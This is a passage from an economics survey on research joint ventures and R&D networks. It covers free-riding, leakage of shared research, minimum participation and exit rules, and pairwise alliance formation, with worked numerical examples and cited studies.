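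In the survey data, consortia had better results when managers described their research as more basic, with an estimate of 0.604 and a standard error of 0.104 in one version. Branstetter and Sakakibara argue that even firms with very similar products may compete little over the results of basic research. If so, the r that matters for an alliance may be well below the r for its members' current products.

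## When do firms stay outside and free-ride?

Weak rivalry makes members less inclined to refuse an applicant but does not itself motivate other firms to apply. A firm that expects to receive the results without joining may prefer to let others pay for the research. A coalition can therefore stay small even when no two firms sell in the same market.

### Free-riding without rivalry

Suppose each of n firms chooses how much research to do, and all of them can use all the results. A firm that does x units of research pays x²/2, and its payoff is X − x²/2, where X is the total research of all n firms. Economists call such research a public good because one firm's use leaves just as much for the others and no firm can stop the others from using it.

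A firm acting alone counts only its own benefit, which is 1 per unit, so it does one unit and stops. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all k of them, so each member does k units. Total research is therefore k² + (n − k), and the payoffs are

member: M(k) = n − k + k²/2

outsider: O(k) = n − k + k² − 1/2

For six firms, this gives:

| Members k | Total research | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
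|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 6 | – | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | – |

All six firms would do best together, at 18 each, but a firm that left would get 25.5, because it would lose 10 units of research and save 17.5 in costs.

The same comparison works for any size. A member that leaves a coalition of k cuts its own research from k units to 1. The other k − 1 members each cut theirs by one unit, because they now have one firm fewer to consider. Total research falls by 2(k − 1), while the leaver saves

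(k² − 1)/2 = (k − 1)(k + 1)/2

A member gains by leaving if (k + 1)/2 is more than 2, which means k is more than 3. This condition does not depend on the number of firms in the industry, so no coalition of more than three is ever internally stable. At three, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a coalition of two or three can last.

Such a coalition adds very little research in a large industry. With 100 firms, a coalition of three raises total research from 100 units to 106, whereas a coalition of all 100 would raise it to 10,000.

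A less demanding agreement should attract more firms. If each of k members does only k/2 units, each firm in a full coalition of six earns 13.5, and a firm that left would earn 13. All six would therefore stay, though each would earn less than the 18 it would get if they all made full effort.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested predictions of this kind in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, few players joined a coalition when members had to do what was best for the coalition as a whole. But less demanding coalitions did not attract more members, so the prediction that easier agreements draw more members may be too optimistic.

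### When does an outsider gain from its rivals' research?

Firms that compete have another reason to care what a coalition does, because its research makes their rivals stronger. Take Cournot firms with identical products, and suppose k members share all their research. If each member's own research is worth a cost reduction of z, every member's unit cost falls by kz. The cost of an outsider falls by skz, where s is the spillover rate. The outsider's output then changes by

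kz[(k + 1)s − k] / (n + 1)

This is positive only if s is above k/(k + 1). When a single firm does the research, the threshold is one half, as in the two-firm example at the start. It rises to 0.75 for three members and 0.9 for nine. An outsider facing a large coalition has many stronger rivals, so nearly all of the research has to leak before the outsider benefits.

In *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, Poyago-Theotoky (1995) studied this kind of industry with one possible coalition. Members share everything with each other, while the spillover rate between any other pair of firms is s. According to Heumesser, Poyago-Theotoky's simulations used ten firms, a price of 300 minus total output, and a starting cost of 50 per unit. A firm spends 25z² on its own research to reduce its unit cost by z. Solving the model with these numbers gives the profits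 below. If all ten firms join, each earns 534 whatever s is, because no firm is left outside to receive a spillover.

| Spillover rate s | Size at which members earn most | Member's profit at that size | Profit of a firm that leaves a coalition of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 725 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 578 | 359 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 541 | 484 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 534 | 517 |
| 1 | 10 | 534 | 546 |

In Heumesser's account, members can block further entry, so the equilibrium size is the one at which they earn most. Poyago-Theotoky finds that this size is usually smaller than the best size, which includes every firm. The gap closes as the spillover rate s rises, because admitting a firm that already receives most of the research threatens members less.

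At s = 1, however, a full coalition passes this equilibrium test even though any firm could raise its profit from 534 to 546 by leaving. The test compares a member's profit with what members earn at neighbouring coalition sizes, but not with what the firm would earn outside. In this example, leaving becomes profitable once s exceeds about 0.96.

Under the ordinary test of internal stability, the largest stable coalition at s = 1 has only three members. The limit is the same in the public-good game, for much the same reason. When all research leaks, every firm has the same production costs, so the profits of members and outsiders differ only by what they spend on research. Each member does k times as much research as an outsider.

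The best coalition size also depends on how welfare is measured. Atallah points out that Poyago-Theotoky counts only the industry's profits, leaving out buyers.

### Coalitions that only coordinate spending

Free-riding is more severe if members learn nothing that outsiders don't. Yi and Shin (2000) model this case with high spillovers. In their model, the spillover rate is the same inside and outside a coalition, so joining doesn't improve a firm's access to research. It only commits the firm to spend what is best for the members as a group, which at high spillovers means spending more.

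Several coalitions can form in this model. According to Heumesser, firms in a small coalition or on their own earn more than members of a larger one. Firms also gain when other firms combine, because the combined group does more research. Yi and Shin find that a single industry-wide coalition is best for society, since its members take every firm's benefit into account and buyers gain from the extra research. But in their simulations, which cover up to nine firms and spillover rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, an industry-wide coalition is never an equilibrium when there are five or more firms, whichever membership rule applies.

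Their exclusive rule differs from Bloch's sequence of proposals. Each firm names the partners it wants, and firms that name exactly the same group form a coalition. A member can leave on its own, but it cannot join another coalition that hasn't named it. Their finding that exclusive membership leads to more research seems surprising given the earlier examples in which refusals did damage.

That can happen in the public-good game. Suppose seven firms form two coalitions of three, with one firm left alone. Total research is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Each coalition member gets a payoff of 14.5, and the lone firm gets 18.5. No member can gain by going off alone, but a member could raise its payoff to 15 by joining the lone firm, where it would do two units of research instead of three.

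Suppose seven firms are split into two coalitions of three and one lone firm. Under open membership, a firm can leave a coalition of three to join the lone firm. The industry then has coalitions of three, two and two, and total research drops to 17. Under exclusive membership, the lone firm refuses, because having a partner would lower its payoff from 18.5 to 15. The power to refuse therefore stops members from moving to a smaller coalition where they would do less research. A single coalition of all seven firms would still be far better, with 49 units of research and a payoff of 24.5 for each firm, but a firm that left it would get 36.5.

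Heumesser notes that Yi and Shin could not settle the comparison of total research by analysis alone because two of the effects conflict, so the finding depends on their simulations. Yi and Shin also show that with five or more firms, unless payoffs meet a further condition, open membership may produce no equilibrium because some firm always wants to move.

Whether members also share information therefore matters, because sharing gives a firm something to lose by staying out. De Bondt and Wu (1997), in *Research Joint Venture Cartels and Welfare*, distinguish coalitions that share information, those that coordinate research efforts, and those that do both. According to Atallah, they find that an industry-wide venture becomes stable even at fairly low levels of sharing.

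Rahimi (2016), in *Three Essays on Research Joint Ventures, Coordination Costs and Environmental R&D*, models an industry where some firms choose their research and output before others. In this model, no venture forms when there are spillovers but firms don't share information. In another model, where firms choose at the same time, high enough costs of running a venture prevent one from forming when spillovers reach the whole industry.

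### When sharing inside causes leaks outside

So far, members have had no control over how much information reaches outsiders. Atallah lets members decide how much to share with each other and assumes that nothing leaks unless they share. If they do, a fraction s of what they share reaches every outsider, because more people know the information and because a government may have required wider disclosure in return for permitting the venture.

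The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Atallah cites Cassiman and Veugelers' 1998 study of Belgian manufacturers, in which cooperating firms leaked less information to others than non-cooperating firms did. He objects that their data cannot separate what reached a firm's partners from what reached everyone else.

Suppose k of the n firms are members. If they share all their research, each member's cost falls by the value of the other k − 1 members' work, and each outsider's cost falls by a fraction s of all k members' work. In the Cournot model this raises members' profits only if

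s < (k − 1)(n − k + 1) / [k(n − k)]

Two members facing ten outsiders would share as long as s is below 0.55. Six members facing four outsiders would share even if everything leaked, because their threshold is above 1. Members share either everything or nothing, since the amount they share doesn't affect whether they are below the threshold. In practice, firms may share only part of their research because sharing is costly or their technologies don't fit together well.

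Atallah then works out how many of ten firms join the coalition. Unlike Poyago-Theotoky's stability test, his also checks whether a member would earn more outside it.

| Leakage s | Members in equilibrium | Best number for society | Do members share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 8 or 9 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 7 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
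| 1 | 2 | 10 | No |

He explains the sizes by three effects of admitting another firm:

- Coordination: the coalition takes one more firm's benefit into account when it sets research spending.
- Information sharing: members gain access to one more firm's results.
- Competition: the newcomer's costs fall, so it takes sales from existing members.

The applicant gains from all three effects, but the competition effect hurts existing members. Leakage weakens all three. Members do less research when more of it escapes, which reduces the value of coordinating and sharing. But the applicant has already received much of the knowledge, so admitting it strengthens a rival by less. Up to a leakage rate of 0.9, the weaker competition effect outweighs the other two changes, so members accept more firms. A larger coalition can also keep sharing at leakage rates that would make a small one stop.

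At s = 1, outsiders receive everything that members share. A coalition would need at least six of the ten firms to gain from sharing, but a member of a coalition that large would earn more by leaving. Smaller coalitions don't share. The only coalition that remains is a pair of firms that coordinate their spending. The collapse is sudden partly because Atallah examined leakage only in steps of 0.1.

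Outsiders in this model free-ride on the coalition's results but still do their own research. As leakage rises, members do less research and outsiders do more, because the coalition's knowledge lets outsiders produce more, which makes further cost savings more valuable to them. At s = 1, each outsider spends more on research than each member does.

### How refusal turns into free-riding

Adding leakage to Yi's know-how model shows when one problem replaces the other. In the earlier example of five firms with A = 20, four members share their know-how and one firm is outside. With leakage, the outsider can use a fraction s of the members' pool without joining. If all five firms join, each earns 17.36.

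| Leakage s | Profit of each of the four members | Profit of the outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.25 | 2.25 | The members refuse the fifth firm |
| 0.5 | 17.36 | 10.03 | The members are indifferent |
| 0.65 | 16.54 | 13.44 | The fifth firm joins |
| 0.8 | 15.73 | 17.36 | The fifth firm is indifferent |
| 1 | 14.69 | 23.36 | The fifth firm stays out |

Joining reduces the existing members' unit cost by 1 and the newcomer's by 4(1 − s), because the newcomer already had the other 4s of savings as an outsider. By the earlier rule for identical products, members gain if 4(1 − s) is less than 2, or s is above 0.5. The newcomer gains only if its saving outweighs the help it gives to four rivals, which requires s below 0.8. No firm pays for research in this model, so the only thing a firm avoids by staying out is giving its know-how to competitors.

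For n firms, all of them join when

(n − 3)/(n − 1) ≤ s ≤ (n − 1)/n

With ten firms, every firm joins voluntarily when the leakage rate is between 0.78 and 0.9. In Atallah's model, where firms also choose and pay for their research, full membership occurs at 0.8 and 0.9. The range is 0.89 to 0.95 with 20 firms and only 0.98 to 0.99 with 100. In a large industry with identical products, every firm would therefore join voluntarily only if the leakage rate fell within a very narrow range.

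Weaker rivalry widens both the range of leakage rates at which members will admit another firm and the range at which that firm wants to join. With five firms and r = 1/3, members admit the fifth at any leakage rate, and the fifth wants to join at rates up to s = 0.89. But when research is expensive, weak rivalry is not enough to bring every firm in. The firms in the public-good game don't compete at all, yet their coalition still stops at three members because each firm wants to avoid paying for research.

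A measured leakage rate would help show which problem a real industry faces, but the timing of leaks matters as well as the amount. Atallah cites Mansfield's finding that information about a new product or process gets out about a year after its discovery, on average. At MCC, members' head start over other firms seems to have been an important advantage. If members can use a year's lead to win customers, an outsider may lose even though it eventually learns everything. But Atallah also notes that Sematech's research benefited chipmakers outside the consortium as well as its members.

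There is also some evidence that leakage is greater in larger coalitions. A 1989 study by Link and Bauer, which Atallah cites, found that research agreements had more participants where firms had more difficulty keeping the benefits of their research to themselves. That fits Atallah's prediction that moderate leakage enlarges a coalition, but larger coalitions may instead cause more leakage, since secrets are harder to keep among many firms.

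## Which rules of entry and exit keep members in?

In the six-firm public-good game, a member of the full coalition earns 18, while a firm that leaves earns 25.5 because the other five keep paying for research. To keep the firm in, a rule must either eliminate this gain of 7.5 or prevent the firm from leaving.

### Minimum participation

Under a minimum participation rule, an agreement takes effect only if enough firms join, and it lapses if membership later falls below the minimum. Suppose the six firms set the minimum at six. A firm that leaves then ends the whole coalition and gets 5.5, rather than the 25.5 it would get by leaving without the rule. It therefore stays in the coalition, where it gets 18.

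A lower threshold also keeps members in. If the agreement needs five members, each of the five stays because it gets 13.5 by staying and 5.5 by leaving, while the sixth firm free-rides. Without any threshold, no more than three would stay. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let the parties choose the threshold. They find that a partial coalition forms with a binding threshold, which would explain why most environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause.

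The threat to stop cooperating if a firm leaves is weak. Once a firm has left, the remaining five earn 13.5 each by continuing and only 5.5 by stopping, so they have a strong reason to sign a new agreement without it. The prospect of further departures may not deter the first firm either. If a second firm left, a third would soon follow, because a member of a four-firm coalition earns 10 and an outsider facing a three-firm coalition earns 11.5. The second firm would then earn 11.5, less than the 13.5 it gets by staying. If firms think this far ahead, the five stay together and the first firm to leave keeps its 25.5.

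Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, suggest writing the coalition's collapse into the agreement, and give the Maastricht treaty as an example. This works only if the remaining members can't simply amend the agreement.

When members do believe the threat, a threshold gives bargaining power to whoever signs last. If five firms think the agreement will lapse without a sixth, the sixth firm's signature is worth 12.5 to each of them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, put the American share at about 32%. Once the United States withdrew, countries with a little over 13% between them could block the treaty. Russia used this position to win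 concessions that, according to Buchner and colleagues, made the treaty less effective.

### Coordination costs

The threat of collapse is more believable when the remaining firms would do better to end the venture. Rahimi assumes that the cost of running a venture makes research more expensive for members as their number grows. The table below comes from Rahimi's simulations of six firms with a spillover rate of one third, in which members coordinate their research spending but learn nothing that outsiders don't. The first column gives the strength of these coordination costs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

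| Coordination costs | Ventures that form | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One of four, one of two | 9.09 in the four, 9.62 in the two |
| 0.25 | One of all six | 8.99 |
| 0.5 and above | None | 8.62 |

At 0.25, if one firm stayed out, the other five would earn 8.50 each in a venture or 8.62 each without one, so they would not form a venture. The firm outside would have nothing to free-ride on, so it does better to join and earn 8.99. At 0.5, a venture of all six would pay each firm only 8.60, and the firms prefer to work alone.

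A modest cost therefore has the same effect here as a participation threshold, though society does not benefit. At this low spillover rate, firms that coordinate their spending do less research. Rahimi's measure of total welfare is 232 with the six-firm venture and 303 with no venture.

The effect is different if members share all their results and nothing leaks out. High coordination costs then make the largest venture bigger in industries of seven or more firms. Eight firms split into groups of six and two when there are no such costs, but seven and one when the costs are at their highest. Rahimi explains that members do less research when coordination is expensive, so a newcomer gains less from joining and becomes a less dangerous rival. In the seven-firm case, a firm that moves from a two-firm venture to a five-firm venture cuts its unit cost by 0.28 without coordination costs, but by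 only 0.04 with high ones. But the existing members' profits change by about 0.3% in either case, so a small change in the assumptions might reverse the result.

### Permission to leave

An alliance contract can also restrict departures directly. Mauleon and colleagues describe three common arrangements: a board of all the partners must agree unanimously to a departure, a partner can leave if it pays damages, or the larger partner can end the alliance after giving notice. For instance, a 2003 agreement between two drug companies allowed MedImmune to end its collaboration with Critical Therapeutics on six months' notice.

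One set of rules, applied to Bloch's model of pooled know-how with identical products, lets a firm move to another alliance only if it wants to, its new partners accept it, and its old partners let it go. Groups of firms can move together on the same terms. An arrangement of alliances is contractually stable if every move that some firms want lacks the consent it needs.

Their example has eight firms and A = 42. The profits below follow from the formula given earlier.

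| Alliances | Profit of each member | A move that most members of an alliance want | Firms that lose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.9 | Six leave together and earn 38.7 | The two left behind fall to 4.9 |
| 7 and 1 | 37.3 and 0.01 | Six of the seven drop the other and earn 41.5 | The dropped firm falls to 2.1 |
| 6 and 2 | 38.7 and 4.9 | Five of the six drop the other and earn 40.1 | The dropped firm falls to 5.4 |
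| 5 and 3 | 34.7 and 15.1 | Two of the three join the five, and all seven earn 37.3 | The firm left behind falls to 0.01 |

If departures need unanimous consent, the firms in the last column block all of these moves. Mauleon and colleagues prove that the industry-wide alliance is then stable, as is any split into two alliances of unequal size. Both results still hold if firms consider how others will react to a move.

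If more than half of an alliance can approve the move, the firms that want it outvote the ones that lose. No other arrangement of the eight firms is stable either. Two alliances of four would merge because every firm gains, and if there are three or more alliances, at least two are small enough to want to merge. Mauleon and colleagues find that no arrangement is stable under majority consent in any industry of eight or more firms. With four to seven firms, some unequal splits are stable, but the industry-wide alliance is stable only when there are three firms.

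Majority consent fails here because large groups gain by expelling a few partners. But it can stop a firm from leaving to free-ride. When one firm leaves the full coalition in the public-good game, the payoff to each of the other five falls from 18 to 13.5, so they have reason to block the exit and enough votes to do so. A coalition may therefore need only a majority rule if free-riding is the main risk, but it needs unanimity if members might expel each other.

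Unanimity protects bad arrangements as well as good ones. If eight firms are split into alliances of five and three, they stay split, although buyers would do better with one alliance. Unanimity also doesn't bring all the firms together. Under Bloch's sequence of proposals, the eight would form alliances of six and two.

Allowing a firm to pay for its partners' consent removes some of the bad arrangements. In the split of five and three, the two firms that want to move can compensate the third. According to Mauleon and colleagues, the industry-wide alliance remains stable even with such payments. But they test whether firms can afford the compensation by adding up a measure proportional to each firm's output, not its profit. Seven of the eight firms would together gain 45.4 in profit by dropping the eighth, which would lose 30.9. The seven could buy its consent and still gain, so in this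 example the right to pay damages and leave would break up the industry-wide alliance.

### Benefits that only members get

A coalition can also keep members in by offering them a benefit that outsiders cannot use. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, developed this idea for climate treaties, where a country that stays out still enjoys the cleaner environment. They link the treaty to a research agreement, so that a country that refuses to cut emissions loses access to the shared research. Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, likewise find that a country has less reason to free-ride if doing so means losing access to foreign technology.

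Like the climate treaty, a research coalition whose results leak needs to offer members some other benefit. Heumesser discusses linking research cooperation between countries to a trade agreement. Companies might offer shared equipment or earlier access to results. In the public-good game, all six firms stay in the coalition only if the benefit is worth at least 7.5 to each.

The members-only benefit must also keep most of its value as more firms join. A technology that gives its users a competitive advantage is worth less to each of them when every rival has it too. Carraro and Siniscalco show that members may then turn away countries that want to join. In the public-good game, each of the five members gains 4.5 when a sixth joins. If the sixth's entry lowers the value of the members-only benefit to each of them by more than 4.5, they will refuse it, and the sixth will be outside because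 it was excluded rather than because it chose to free-ride.

Linkage also depends on whether members would really exclude a firm that breaks the terms. Buchner and colleagues used a simulation of the world economy to test whether the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union could bring the United States back into the Kyoto Protocol by making research cooperation conditional on its return. The figures below show total discounted consumption from 1990 to 2050, in the model's units, for the case where research cooperation gives its members a large amount of extra knowledge.

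| | US joins climate and research cooperation | US joins research cooperation only | Others shut the US out of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.603 | 22.695 | 22.438 |
| European Union | 28.016 | 28.010 | 27.980 |
| Japan | 12.184 | 12.179 | 12.107 |

The United States would cooperate on both climate and research if the only alternative were exclusion. But if it refused to cooperate on climate, the European Union and Japan would do better to keep sharing research with it, and the former Soviet Union ranks the outcomes in the same order. The United States can therefore ignore the threat of exclusion. The results vary erratically with the value of cooperation, so individual figures deserve little weight. But over the period to 2050, Buchner and colleagues found no value at which all three partners preferred to carry out the threat.

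Competing firms might find such a threat easier to carry out. In the know-how model with identical products, a coalition of four earns more with the fifth firm outside. But its members would also want to exclude a firm that accepted all their terms.

### Subsidies and official pressure

The firms in the public-good game cannot keep everyone in the coalition by paying one another. Five of them could pay the sixth 7.5 to join, and each would still be better off. But each of the five would then prefer to leave and be paid to return. Giving every firm what it could get by leaving would take 153, but the full coalition earns only 108. Buchner and colleagues note that, among identical countries, such payments work only if some countries have committed to staying.

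A government can subsidize members to keep them in. In this game, a firm gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving a coalition of k firms, so each member needs a subsidy of that size to stay. For a coalition of six, the subsidy is 7.5 per firm, or 45 in total. For a coalition of ten, it is 31.5 per firm, when membership itself is worth only 50. Most of the money would be wasted on a member that did little research, so the government would also have to check what members do.

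A subsidy can be much cheaper when the problem is that members keep a newcomer out. In the earlier case where no entry fee could satisfy everyone (five firms with A = 11.5), the members' losses exceed the newcomer's gain by only 0.22. A government could make up the difference, and buyers would gain about 17.4 from lower prices. But the government would need to know these figures quite accurately, and the members would have good reason to exaggerate their losses.

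Governments can sometimes offer something better than money. The three groups behind the television Grand Alliance, for example, were competing for the official standard. If each had a one-in-three chance of winning, a merger that gave each a third of the prize would leave each group's expected payoff the same and remove the risk of getting nothing. Any improvement from combining the three systems would be an additional gain.

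The risk of exclusion was also credible to the groups, because the Federal Communications Commission had to choose a standard and would lose nothing by leaving a group out. The groups therefore had a strong reason to merge even without the Commission's urging, so it is hard to tell how much that urging mattered. For most joint research, a regulator has no comparable prize to award.

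## What happens when firms ally in pairs?

Two firms can form a partnership without anyone else's consent, and rivals do much of their joint research in pairs. Goyal and Joshi (2000), in *Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly*, point out that some firms have many partners while others have few or none. A firm's partners often have no agreement with each other. In the late 1980s and 1990s, for example, Bayer worked with both Bristol-Myers and Hoechst, which did not work together.

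The models in earlier sections put each firm in a single club whose members all share with one another, so they cannot describe the overlapping partnerships that are possible in a network. Five firms can divide themselves into clubs in 52 ways, but they can form 1,024 different networks.

Existing partners also cannot veto new ones. In the know-how model with five firms and identical products, a club of four refuses the fifth firm because it would gain four units of know-how at once. If the fifth firm instead links with only one of the four, and each of the two shares only its own know-how, both firms' unit costs fall by 1 and each produces 2/3 of a unit more. The other three firms each produce 1/3 of a unit less, but they cannot block the link.

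Economists usually look for a pairwise stable network, in which no firm gains by cutting a link and no two firms both gain by adding one. When links are almost free and each lowers both partners' costs by a fixed amount, Goyal and Joshi find that the only stable network of Cournot competitors is the complete network, where every pair is linked. The same firms might have excluded some rivals if they had formed a club instead of allying in pairs.

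The result depends on how the firms compete. If they compete on price with identical products, a firm makes money only if its costs are lower than every other firm's. The partners of such a firm earn nothing from their links to it, so they cut them, and the only stable network has no links. Goyal and Joshi treat this as an extreme case, since even slight differences between products change the incentives.

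### Four competing firms

So far, a link has always brought the same saving. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2001), in *R&D Networks*, let firms choose how much research to do once they know their partners. Partners share all their results, but each firm sets its research to maximise its own profit. Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2026), in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle*, restate the model in a form that is easy to work through.

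In this model, n Cournot firms sell identical products. A firm that does e units of research pays ce², where c measures how expensive research is, and lowers its own unit cost and that of each partner by e. As before, A is the gap between the highest price buyers would pay and the initial unit cost.

When a firm's own cost falls by 1, its output rises by n/(n + 1). Each rival whose cost also falls by 1 takes back 1/(n + 1) of that. A firm with k partners therefore gains only (n − k)/(n + 1) in output from each unit of research, and it stops when

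ce = q(n − k)/(n + 1)

where q is its output. If every firm has k partners, each one's cost falls by (k + 1)e, so q = [A + (k + 1)e]/(n + 1). Putting the two equations together gives

e = A(n − k) / [c(n + 1)² − (n − k)(k + 1)]

With four firms, A = 1 and c = 1, the results are as follows. Total welfare is all profits plus the buyers' surplus.

| Partners of each firm | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Profit per firm | Total welfare |
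|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.020 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.316 | 0.044 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.058 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.054 | 0.671 |

Each extra partner reduces the research a firm does, because more of the benefit goes to competitors. When four firms are all partners with one another, they do so little research that their costs fall only as much as if they had all worked alone. In the model, the same holds for any number of firms, because the cost reduction depends on (n − k)(k + 1), where n is the number of firms and k is the number of partners each has. This expression equals n both when k is 0 and when k is n − 1. Buyers therefore pay the same price in the complete network as with no partnerships. The four firms still benefit, because each spends only a sixteenth as much on research.

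All four firms would earn more with two partners each (0.058) than with three (0.054), but they end up with three. Starting from two partners each, two unlinked firms can raise their profits to 0.080 by linking, which lowers the other two firms' profits to 0.036. Those two then link with each other, and all four earn 0.054. This complete network is stable because any two firms that cut their link would fall back to 0.036 each.

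Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez conclude that competing firms may have too much incentive to form links. In this example, a limit of two partners per firm would raise total welfare by 17%, and firms and buyers would both gain. But the firms would have to enforce the limit, because any two of them could profit by breaking it together.

Firms also find it hard to keep a rival out. If three of the four link with one another, they drive the fourth out of the market and earn about 0.099 each. But one of the three can raise its profit to 0.116 by linking with the fourth, which then earns 0.011 instead of nothing. The other two firms' profits fall to 0.060 each, and they too gain by linking with the fourth.

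In the working-paper version of their study, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2000) find that firms can sometimes force a rival out of the market by choosing the right partners, and that some of the resulting unequal networks are stable.

### Partners in separate markets

If the four firms sell in separate markets, a partner's lower costs take no sales away. Each firm's research then brings its partners' costs down and leads them to produce more, which makes further savings more valuable to them. Research has to be more expensive for the example to work, because at c = 1 the firms in a complete network would encourage one another to do ever more. At c = 2 each firm does

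e = A / (4c − k − 1)

With A = 1, this rises from 0.143 for a firm working alone to 0.25 for one with three partners. The reduction in unit cost grows from 0.143 to 1, and profit grows from 0.286 to 0.875. The complete network is again stable, but here it is also best for the firms and society.

Weak competition has a similar effect. *The Effects of Connectivity, Proximity and Market Structure on R&D Networks* finds that research rises with the number of links when competition is weak, but falls as links are added when the products are close substitutes. Among close competitors, alliances in pairs may therefore include every firm but lead to too little research, whereas a club with a veto tends to leave firms out.

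### When each link costs money

Real partnerships take staff and money. In the second part of their paper, Goyal and Joshi again assume that each link lowers both partners' unit costs by a fixed amount, but now each partner also pays f for the link.

A firm's output rises by the same amount with each link, but its profit is the square of its output, so every new link is worth more than the last. If two firms each gain from keeping a partner, they would also gain from linking with each other. A stable network can therefore contain only one group, in which every firm is linked to every other, while the remaining firms have no partners. Goyal and Joshi call this a dominant group. Identical firms can end up very unequal only because some linked up earlier.

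The table applies their conditions to ten firms, with A = 80 and a saving of 1 per link. The last column comes from a model of gradual change, described below.

| Cost of a link to each partner | Stable group sizes | Size that lasts longest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 to 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 7 to 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 to 8 | 8 |

Small groups become stable as links get more expensive, because less competition is enough to make an outsider's first link unprofitable. At a cost of 12.5, groups of two to five are stable. At 13, links in groups of two or three cost more than they earn, and the only stable outcomes are a group of four and no links. At slightly higher costs, no firms form partnerships.

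Firms with many links gain more from another one, so they may pay poorly connected firms to work with them. With five firms and A = 20, suppose one hub firm has links to the other four, which have none with each other. If a link costs 4.6, each of the four gains only 3.56 from its link and would normally cut it. The hub can pay each of them the missing 1.04 and still earn 13.4 after all its costs, compared with 11.1 if no firm had links. The other four end up with 5.4 each.

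None of the four gains enough from linking with another to cover the cost, so this star-shaped network is stable. Goyal and Joshi show that stars with one or several hubs can be stable only when firms can make such payments. Stars may explain arrangements like Bayer's, where two partners of the same firm do not work together. A firm might also have many partners because it is large or has better technology, but this model assumes that firms are identical.

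### Gradual change and mistakes

Pairwise stability often allows several outcomes, as the middle column of the table shows. Dawid and Hellmann (2012), in *The Evolution of R&D Networks*, try to narrow them down by modeling how the network changes over time. In each period, a random pair of firms reconsiders its link. The two firms usually do whatever is profitable at that moment, but occasionally they do the opposite, by mistake or as an experiment. When these deviations are very rare, the industry spends nearly all its time in the networks that take the most deviations to leave relative to the number needed to reach them.

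When a link costs 8, the industry tends to settle at a group of nine firms, because leaving that size takes more mistakes than returning to it. The group grows from nine to ten only if five firms link with an outsider by mistake, after which the outsider wants more partners. Shrinking from nine to eight also takes five mistakes. Moving from eight to nine takes three, and moving from ten to nine takes four.

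Dawid and Hellmann find that the group that lasts typically has only one possible size, which falls steadily as links become more expensive. But because firms reconsider only one link at a time, they may keep a set of links that they would be better off dropping entirely. When a link costs 8 and all ten firms are linked with one another, a firm would lose by cutting any one link but gain by cutting all nine.

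Dawid and Hellmann also find that the networks that last are always inefficient. Their numerical analysis suggests that these networks have too few links, whereas the network in the four-firm example had too many. The two models differ in how links affect research. In Dawid and Hellmann's model, as in Goyal and Joshi's, each link lowers a firm's costs by the same amount however many partners it has. In Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model, each additional partner reduces a firm's incentive to do research. Whether an industry has too many partnerships therefore depends largely on whether firms cut back their own research when they take on partners.

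### When firms foresee reactions

Firms in the models so far look only at the immediate effect of a link. *R&D Network Formation with Myopic and Farsighted Firms* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2018) compares such short-sighted firms with ones that consider how others will respond. It also assumes that knowledge travels along the whole chain of partnerships, so if firms 1 and 3 both work with firm 2, they also learn from each other.

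This assumption makes each connected group resemble one of Bloch's clubs. A link to one member now gives a newcomer access to everything the group knows, so members again have a motive to exclude newcomers. With identical products and at least eight firms, short-sighted firms form two groups of nearly equal size. When most firms are farsighted, the larger group has about three-quarters of the industry, which is close to Bloch's result even though firms now agree only in pairs.

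The earlier example of eight firms split into groups of six and two shows the difference. Dropping one of the six is profitable only if that firm does not join the pair. A short-sighted firm would cut its link to a member that has no other partner, while a farsighted one would keep the link.

Foresight can also make exclusion more common. In *The Effect of Entry on R&D Networks*, Petrakis and Tsakas (2016) study two established firms and a possible entrant, and assume that firms cannot break links they have formed. They find that two firms link and leave the third out more often than pairwise stability would predict. The established firms may form a link they would not otherwise want in order to deter entry.

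Mauleon and colleagues also add participants, such as universities and public bodies, that accept every link as long as they do not make a loss. These participants can connect all the firms in one group, which is the best outcome for society in their model. As evidence, they cite data on government-sponsored research networks in nine Japanese regions from 2001 to 2007. Six regions had one large group and three had two. In Kinki, universities averaged 13.5 links and firms averaged 6.2.

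The data match the model only loosely. Among the regions with two groups, the larger group contained about 80% of the firms in Tohoku and Kanto but only about half in Okinawa. Firms in the same region may also sell entirely different products. They would then have no reason to exclude one another, and the networks could have the same shape for reasons unrelated to foresight.

### Evidence from American companies

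König, Liu and Zenou (2019), in a paper also titled *R&D Networks*, measured how firms affect their partners and competitors. They combined two databases of research alliances with company accounts. Their sample covers 1,186 American firms and 1,010 collaborations between 1967 and 2006. They assumed that an alliance lasts five years and counted firms in the same narrow industry category as competitors.

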